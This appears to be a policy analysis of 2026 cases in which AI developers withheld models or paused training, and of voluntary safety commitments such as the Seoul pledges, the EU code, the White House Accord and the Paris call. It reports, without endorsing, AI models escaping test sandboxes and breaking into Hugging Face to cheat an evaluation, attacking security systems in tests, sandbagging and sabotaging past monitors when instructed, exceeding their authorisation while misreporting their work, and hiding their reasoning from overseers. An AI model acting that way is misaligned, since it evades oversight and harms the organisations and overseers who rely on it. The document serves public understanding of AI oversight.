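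The order looks improvised for two other reasons. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its launch and approved its release. Export control experts questioned whether the department had the authority to act, because customers use the model remotely and the regulations do not cover remote access. Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. None of this proves that the stated security concern was a pretext.

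The department relaxed the order on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, including their foreign employees, Tech Policy Press reported in *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupted ordinary coding work more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help its testers and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote only that officials had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented", so it is unclear which of these changes persuaded them.

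### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines this as the ability to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

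OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests behind this decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, Astra took over a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

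OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it improved the safeguards. On 3 September it released the model first to a limited set of organisations and promised access for paying ChatGPT users and API customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Ordinary users could use Astra to review code for weaknesses but not to build attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Only a small group of testers initially got the advanced cyber functions, with other vetted defenders to follow. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this with Anthropic's restriction of Mythos, but OpenAI promised that its paying customers would get the restricted version within days, while Anthropic's customers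 had waited two months for Fable 5.

OpenAI decided that the safeguards were sufficient partly because Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts requesting forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and other protections still had to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. OpenAI also set traps in a simulated test to see whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems when they could not solve their task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of runs, and Astra in none.

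But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade detection, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that OpenAI's monitors missed. OpenAI had not seen it do this unprompted, and released it with extra monitoring. The finding still weakens the case for release somewhat, because good behaviour in tests is less reassuring when a model can hide what it is doing.

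On 28 September, OpenAI halted the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Blocking cyberattack requests would not prevent these problems, because they can occur even when the user is honest. For example, a company that asks such a model to tidy up its files might find that it had also changed other systems without saying so.

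OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. It brought out GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.

### Google and Meta

Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026 and restricted initial access to it. Earlier that month, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

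Both companies had also disclosed that their models had broken into outside companies during cybersecurity tests. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, which Google disclosed in September after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. Meta disclosed its case in August and blamed it on a mistake in the test set-up that gave Muse access to the internet. It is unclear whether these break-ins influenced either company's decision about its new model.

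### Pauses in training

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation of their hacking ability. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and about a week later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

OpenAI responded by pausing some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it isolated its training systems more strictly, expanded monitoring and raised its standards for the models' behaviour. It then resumed smaller-scale work but held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra until it had set stricter requirements for them. It restarted the large run on 28 August and kept some small experiments on hold. Astra had not taken part in the break-in, so OpenAI was acting on a weakness in how it trained and tested models generally.

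Those changes did not prevent another escape in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models on 20 September, and resumed training and internal use on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, which may be an error for 20 September.

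During the pause OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services, then using them to move between systems and reach the live internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws and cut off internet access for frontier training before resuming training. In late October METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, announced they had found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

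This is probably the best evidence that a short pause can be useful, because OpenAI found specific faults and fixed them. It also shows how little the company knew about its own defences during training.

Anthropic's delay, announced on 30 November, is unusual because no particular incident caused it. Amodei said the company had postponed pretraining its next model mainly to protect the weights better against theft and to improve alignment, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Anthropic had already moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and was moving over 100 more. It was also setting up highly restricted computing clusters to make its model designs harder to steal. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* initially describes the postponement as a delayed release, but the model has not been trained yet. The delay is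 due to last at least six weeks, so by early December it was too soon to know whether Anthropic would extend it.

The announcement did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors. The company's shares rose 15.9% that day, the Associated Press reported, though they were recovering from a fall the week before, and other news may have contributed.

### Employees' doubts about unreleased models

Six days before Anthropic's announcement, Axios published Mills's report that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether some unreleased models could be released safely. The report cited more than two dozen anonymous sources, who said some of the models hid their reasoning or invented misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, some employees thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models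 altogether.

Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* notes that the Axios report includes no response from executives to that accusation. On the wider issue, OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that its responsibility "starts in training" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026). Anthropic also mentioned the delay to pretraining.

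Neither company denied the report in these replies, and some of it fits what OpenAI has published. OpenAI had found in September that GPT-6 Astra could evade its monitors, but only when testers instructed it to. The employees described newer models and more serious behaviour. The report had more than two dozen sources, so the worry is probably common inside the companies. That number doesn't make it likely that most employees share the worry, or that the models are as hard to control as the sources believe.

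The employees discussed keeping future frontier models inside the companies, or stopping the training of even more advanced ones. Exame (2026) noted that neither company had announced such a decision for its next generation of models. Another possibility was to let outsiders benefit from a model through science or business products that don't expose its full capabilities. Something similar already happens, since a model can have effects outside the company well before it goes on sale. The mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that he had produced with help from a research version of Claude. The communities behind the proof-checking software Lean and its library Mathlib said they had verified the proof.

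### Releases that went ahead

Meanwhile, both companies kept releasing models. On 17 November, a week before the Axios report, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for paying ChatGPT users and API customers. On 23 November it began offering a version of Sol for everyday conversation.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to replace GPT-6 Astra. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken it on some coding tests, and Google's cheaper Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher on the overall index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Soon after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour, OpenAI began selling GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 62 on that index, about five points above GPT-6 Astra, and cost 20% less to use.

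The earlier decision still gave OpenAI seven more weeks to work on the problem, and customers never got a model that the company's own researchers considered unsafe. But it did not lower the level of capability that OpenAI was willing to sell. The company rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity too, and found it harder to monitor than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

### The cases compared

| Case | Main concern | Held back | Decision by | Length and outcome |
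|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fake news, spam and impersonation | Larger versions, from the public | OpenAI | Nine months; full release |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Help with biological weapons | Release | Anthropic | Almost a week; released after tests |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hacking ability | Access for the public | Anthropic | Two months until Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards; Mythos versions still restricted |
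| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Jailbreak and foreign military use | Access for foreigners by order, for everyone in practice | US Commerce Department; Anthropic extended it to all users | 18 days of controls; Fable 5 restored with a new classifier, Mythos 5 for selected organisations |
| GPT-6 Astra, summer and autumn 2026 | Critical cyber capability | Release, then the strongest cyber functions | OpenAI | Several weeks' delay; general release with those functions restricted |
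| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Exceeding its authorisation | Release | OpenAI | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed after seven weeks |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Unclear | Wider initial access | Google | Unclear |
| Muse model, by September 2026 | Safety and security | Release | Meta | Unclear |
| OpenAI training, summer 2026 | Hugging Face break-in | Some frontier training | OpenAI | Two weeks, longer for some large runs; resumed under stricter controls |
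| OpenAI training, September 2026 | Model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | OpenAI | 11 days; training and internal use resumed after repairs |
| Anthropic pretraining, from November 2026 | Theft of weights and alignment | Start of the next training run | Anthropic | At least six weeks; due to start in January |

Except for the suspension of Fable 5, the developers made these decisions themselves. They also decided when the danger had become acceptable, usually based on their own tests. Where the outcome is known, the developer generally sold the same model or a stronger one after the delay, often with new safeguards. None of the developers permanently gave up a dangerous capability.

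Developers held back GPT-2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview mainly because people might misuse them. Since July 2026, developers have also acted because models might cause harm on their own or be stolen. These risks help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic have started to delay training as well.

This record is probably incomplete, because developers have more reason to publicise a delay that makes them look responsible than to mention a model they quietly dropped or a staff warning they overruled. The known cases show that developers sometimes hold models back, but not how often they have released models they should have held back.

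## Promises that several developers or governments have made together

Developers made most of these decisions alone, but many had also signed joint promises about dangerous models. This section compares those promises by who signed them, whether the signatories share a capability threshold or each choose their own, what they must withhold when a model reaches it, who checks compliance, and what happens to a company that breaks a promise.

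### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to President Biden's administration. By the end of the year the number of companies had risen to 15, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders test new models before release, to protect unreleased weights from theft, and to report publicly what each model could and could not do. These promises applied only to models more powerful than the best ones then available. The companies did not define a dangerous level of capability or say what they would do if a test revealed one. A company could therefore test a model, publish alarming results and release it anyway without breaking its promises.

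Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company might protect its weights well without disclosing how, so these scores are better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor security, though the public cannot tell which of the two explains a low score.

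### The Seoul promise to hold models back

In May 2024, 16 AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Four more companies joined later, including the chipmaker Nvidia.

Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and to explain what it would do if a model reached one. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if "mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds." This is the strongest promise that American and Chinese developers have made together, because it covers development as well as release. But each company chooses its own thresholds. The companies agreed only that they should seek advice on them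 from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate.

The pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 closely matched the Seoul promise. Anthropic's current policy lets it go ahead if a competitor has an equally capable model, which is hard to reconcile with a promise not to deploy an unsafe model "at all". However, the Seoul promise lets signatories define thresholds by estimated risk and the circumstances of deployment, as well as by capability. Anthropic could therefore argue that its threshold concerns only its model's marginal risk, but nobody is responsible for deciding whether that argument is good enough.

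The companies also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. METR's 2025 comparison of these frameworks found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published one. The other eight were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The 12 include xAI, which had published only a draft by the deadline and finished it in August 2025. The count doesn't measure whether companies followed their frameworks.

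In August 2025, 60 British members of parliament accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promise to be open about testing, *Time* magazine reported. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published the first safety information about the model roughly three weeks later. The company said it was keeping its commitments. The signatories to those commitments had not appointed anyone to settle such disputes or agreed on a penalty for violations.

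In their final statement from the Paris summit, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, the participating countries only "note the voluntary commitments" made in Seoul.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not among the Seoul signatories. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made separate safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance, according to an analysis by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their promises included testing their models for dangers and protecting their data. These partly overlap with the Seoul commitments, but the two groups did not promise each other anything.

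### What developers tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about attempts to misuse models, worrying new capabilities, and flaws that let people get around a model's safeguards.

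A developer may discover that a certain way of disguising questions about viruses gets past its classifiers. Competitors often use similar safeguards, so the same trick may work on their models. If the developer warns them privately, they can fix the problem before the trick spreads.

The agreement doesn't require a company that receives such a warning to delay or withdraw a model. The members have no shared threshold for when a capability is too dangerous to release. The Forum doesn't publish the warnings, so outsiders cannot tell how often members send them or whether anyone acts on them. xAI and the Chinese developers were not members when the Forum announced the agreement.

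### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's code for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but developers use it to show that they comply with a binding law, the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most powerful models, which the law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations.

About two dozen companies have signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, but must demonstrate compliance another way.

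Under the safety chapter, a developer must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. For each danger, it defines measurable levels of risk, usually based on what the model can do, and says which levels it considers acceptable. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for instance by restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it.

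Two developers can follow this procedure, each setting a measurable level and applying it, and still reach different decisions. One might refuse to release a model that helps a beginner grow a known virus. Another might accept that risk if its classifiers stop most such requests, but refuse to release a model that helps design a new virus. The same figure of 10^25 calculations applies to every developer, but it determines which models need this assessment, not which are too dangerous.

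The code requires much stricter checks than the Seoul commitments. A developer must use independent outside evaluators unless its model is demonstrably as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or it cannot find anyone qualified. It must send the European AI Office its framework and a report on each model, and report serious incidents within days. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks the underlying law up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

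### Industry-led measures in 2026

Governments moved away from this approach at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, had focused heavily on safety, and 28 signatories endorsed its declaration. The New Delhi Declaration emphasises "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk notes fits the position of the Trump administration. The declaration has no capability threshold or rule for withholding a model. Several developers made separate commitments in New Delhi, but these were about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

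In the United States, industry pushback helped shape the voluntary review of new models that Trump ordered in June. An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days for the review instead of 30, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

At a White House meeting on 4 August, officials tried to clear up confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia took part, but that the resulting rules stayed private, which annoyed smaller developers. A developer that has not seen the rules cannot prepare for them, and the public cannot judge whether a company follows them.

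The next agreement was public. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day. The companies committed to four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

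- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with what they reveal.

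The Accord covers training, so it addresses the kind of failure that led OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face. But the companies promised only to fix problems, not to stop using or selling a model in the meantime. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the signing because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. The Accord would have required OpenAI to work on that fault but allowed it to release the model while doing so.

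The outside audit could be the most useful part, but the signatories left nearly all of its terms undefined. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that they set no qualifications for auditors, no rules on independence and no duty to publish results. They also did not say what a board must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. Each company can choose and pay its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that no common testing method exists. If Google's auditor spent a month trying to jailbreak a model and xAI's auditor spent a week reading internal documents, both companies could say they had passed an independent audit.

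The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. National Law Review sees some promise in this because technology changes quickly, and a legal duty to have effective controls and independent tests might last longer than detailed rules about how to build a model.

Others expect less of the Accord. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called it "deeply unimpressive" because companies can decide for themselves what counts as safety, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). The signatories did not agree on any consequences for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a formal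 version of industry self-regulation.

It is hard to credit the Accord with any particular change so far. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to the company, and that the Accord advocated similar steps for the whole industry. But Anthropic had committed to using such evaluators before the Accord existed, and Sam Altman had said OpenAI would do the same, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported in mid-September. Stronger evidence of the Accord's effect would be an audit at Meta or xAI that led the company to change a model or delay its release.

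### The Paris call

Twenty countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, proposed in a joint statement on 22 September that UN members explore creating an institution to set standards, help with verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed." They did not say what the thresholds should be. Trump told the General Assembly the same day that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

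Seven weeks later, some of them signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, an initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists those who had signed on 9 November:

- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
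- **Civil society:** LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French think tank Ifri.

BetaKit noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and xAI is not on the list either. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to sign both the Accord and the Paris call. Most of the other companies that signed do not compete with them at the frontier. Synthesia, for example, makes software for producing videos with artificial presenters.

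Some reports list different supporters. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* includes Japan, which is not on the official list. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also took part, though Britain is not listed as a signatory.

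The signatories want to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If this works, a reader could compare OpenAI's results with Anthropic's without deciphering two different system cards. The framework could lead to a shared threshold, but the signatories have not agreed on one.

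They also committed to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", with independent evaluators and under those authorities' oversight. How much this requires depends on the standards, and a developer has little to comply with where its national authority has not set any. The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has not signed and prefers to let companies regulate themselves.

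The call's signatories also promise to share information and set up early warnings of serious cyber incidents and losses of control. BetaKit reports that the companies also agreed to shut systems down when things go wrong. These measures could limit the damage once a model has escaped or taken part in an attack, but the call doesn't oblige developers to withhold a model from the public if tests suggest it could do either.

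France and Canada published slightly different versions of the text. The French version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification, transparency, incident reporting and risk management among the areas where the signatories want immediate results. The same sentence in the Canadian version does not mention verification. It is unclear whether this was a late change or a mistake. A reference to verification would not by itself give anyone the power to inspect a developer.

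The call is not binding, and Libnanews found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the statement's contents but that it would "never work" without regulators to follow up. In early December the call was less than a month old, and it was too soon to judge compliance.

### Joint testing by national institutes

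The Paris signatories expect national AI institutes to help make test results comparable. These institutes have cooperated since November 2024 in what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

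In their first joint exercise, several institutes tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, several languages and how often it invented facts when summarising text. Small differences in how they ran the tests could change the results. They later tested other models' safeguards in ten languages, and in 2025 they tested AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking ability. They used these exercises mainly to improve their testing methods, not to decide whether a developer should release a model.

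The American and British institutes came closer to that in late 2024, when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their public release. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institutes access voluntarily. The institutes could warn the developers about a problem but had no power to block a release.

Two members, Canada and the United Kingdom, later renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). Burnham has asked the UK AI Security Institute to work with industry on new international standards, according to Elbalad News' *كارني يرحب بمبادرة رئيس الوزراء البريطاني لتعزيز التعاون الدولي بشأن الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic-language report from 1 December. He plans to make AI a priority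 when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

### The texts compared

None of these texts sets a level of dangerous capability at which all signatories must withhold a model. Only the Seoul commitments and the EU code require a developer to withhold a model because of its risks, and in both cases the developer decides how much risk is too much. The EU code is also the only one with a public authority that can impose fines, though the fines are for breaking the AI Act rather than the code itself.

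| Text | Who signed | Threshold | What signatories must hold back | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies by July 2024 | None | Nothing specified | The companies and testers they choose | No penalty |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 20 companies, including three or more from China | Each company sets its own | Development and deployment, if the company cannot keep risks below its threshold | No inspector; companies report publicly | No penalty |
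| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | The Forum's members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | None | Nothing | No public check | No public penalty |
| EU code, safety chapter, July 2025 | Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and xAI, but not Meta | Each company sets its own; a common computing figure helps decide which models the chapter covers | Development, release or use, if the company finds the risk unacceptable | Outside evaluators in most cases, and the European AI Office | Possible fines under the AI Act |
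| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Governments | None | Nothing | Nobody | No penalty |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Trump, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia | None | Nothing specified; companies must fix problems | Internal teams, auditors the companies choose, and board committees | No penalty |
| Paris call, November 2026 | Six states, ten companies and four civil society organisations | None so far; a common testing framework is planned | No condition for release; companies agree to shut systems down in an emergency | Independent evaluators and national authorities | No penalty specified |

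## The case for leaving each release to its developer

Some people don't regret that these texts set no common limit. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. When Amodei proposed in September that the industry slow down, and Altman agreed, Sacks told them to "go ahead". "You guys are the frontier," he wrote in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes. He argued that if their unreleased models frighten them, they can hold the models back without anyone's permission, and that they don't need a new regulator or an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

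Other opponents of a common limit care more about open weights or about China, so their arguments need separate answers.

### Competition, liability and good examples

Sacks thinks developers already have commercial reasons to be careful, because a developer whose model enables a seriously damaging cyberattack faces "massive product-liability exposure" and customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. He wrote that after the Hugging Face break-in, it was "simply good business" for OpenAI and Anthropic to give up some of their models' power for reliability. Two weeks later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which seemed to support his view, since few customers want a model that goes beyond its instructions.

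Under liability law, the developer, who knows the model best, judges which capabilities are too dangerous and pays if it is wrong, so nobody else has to decide in advance. The developer's incentive to judge well is about to get stronger in Europe. Constantin (2026) points out in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that from 9 December the EU will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability. An injured person will then have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless.

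Liability works best for ordinary failures, such as a model that deletes a family's photographs. The victims of an engineered virus may never have used the model that helped design it. To win damages, they would have to find out which model the attacker used and show that its help made a difference. Even then, no developer could pay for a pandemic. The EU rules also compensate only individuals, so a company could not use them to recover its losses from a cyberattack.

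Competition can also make caution costly. Willison (2026) quotes the AI policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who notes that developers earn back a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up. An extra week of testing is certain to reduce that income, but a developer that skips it may never be sued.

Developers could face both liability and safety rules. Amodei's November proposal would leave companies liable for harm even if they had complied with the new rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). So the disagreement is about whether, after a catastrophe, victims could trace the harm to a developer and whether the developer could pay.

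Good practice can also spread by example. Anthropic has long tried to start what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which one developer shows that a responsible practice is workable and others copy it to avoid losing staff or customers. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few recruits have done so.

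Some practices did spread among developers, including safety frameworks and, at least in writing, the promise to halt if safeguards were not ready. But Anthropic dropped that promise before it had to act on it. The race to the top can replace a common limit only if developers also copy practices that might make them lose their lead.

Amodei still believes in the race to the top but no longer thinks it is enough. He concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that Anthropic speeds up the whole field when it leads. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that developers had to pace themselves as well as invest in safety, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. According to InfoCom, by November he was arguing that a single company could endanger the public by abandoning its voluntary commitments.

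In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the thezvi blog, objects that Dario Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If the technical problem is harder than Amodei assumes, developers could all copy the best existing practice and still lose control of a model.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain influence over the rules or officials that should constrain them, and use it to their own advantage. The opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (Townhall, 2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and never approved a new major carrier in 40 years.

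Sacks made the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025. He wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025), and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the criticism "perplexing". According to The Decoder, he said Anthropic had backed California's transparency law because the federal government was slow to act, and that simple national standards could protect smaller firms.

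In August 2026 Sacks attacked the idea of a federal body that would test models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that models would wait in line to be tested, as new drugs and aircraft wait years for approval.

A government can require tests without holding up releases indefinitely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework in which a federal agency must evaluate each frontier model, but the developer may release the model if the agency misses its deadline. The drawback is that an understaffed agency would let models through untested.

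Sacks's argument about cost is harder to dismiss, because an audit can cost a small developer about as much as a large one. If an audit cost $5 million a year, it would take less than 0.01% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which was running at about $65 billion in August, but half the revenue of a startup that brings in $10 million. Townhall's columnist thinks liability would weigh more heavily on Anthropic than audits would, because liability grows with the harm a product does.

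Some small developers compete by selling models built for particular tasks. Sacks says these models put pressure on the big companies because they are cheaper and faster but still useful, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. That pressure would weaken if rules for frontier models raised small developers' costs. The proposed rules would apply to models trained with at least 10^25 calculations, while leading models now take about 10^27, a hundred times as many. In October Sacks wrote that a draft bill by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported.

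Amodei had answered the general charge in August, when he said Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies down and help smaller competitors, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Anthropic's proposed rules would apply only to developers that exceed the computing threshold and also either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development, as the newsletter Newcomer notes. The startup with $10 million in revenue would be exempt unless it spent more than $1 billion on that research and development.

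Opponents of heavy regulation have asked for this kind of exemption themselves. Writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds startups, Appenzeller and Perault argued that steep compliance costs would make the market more concentrated, and they recommended basing regulatory thresholds on revenue (*To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, 2025).

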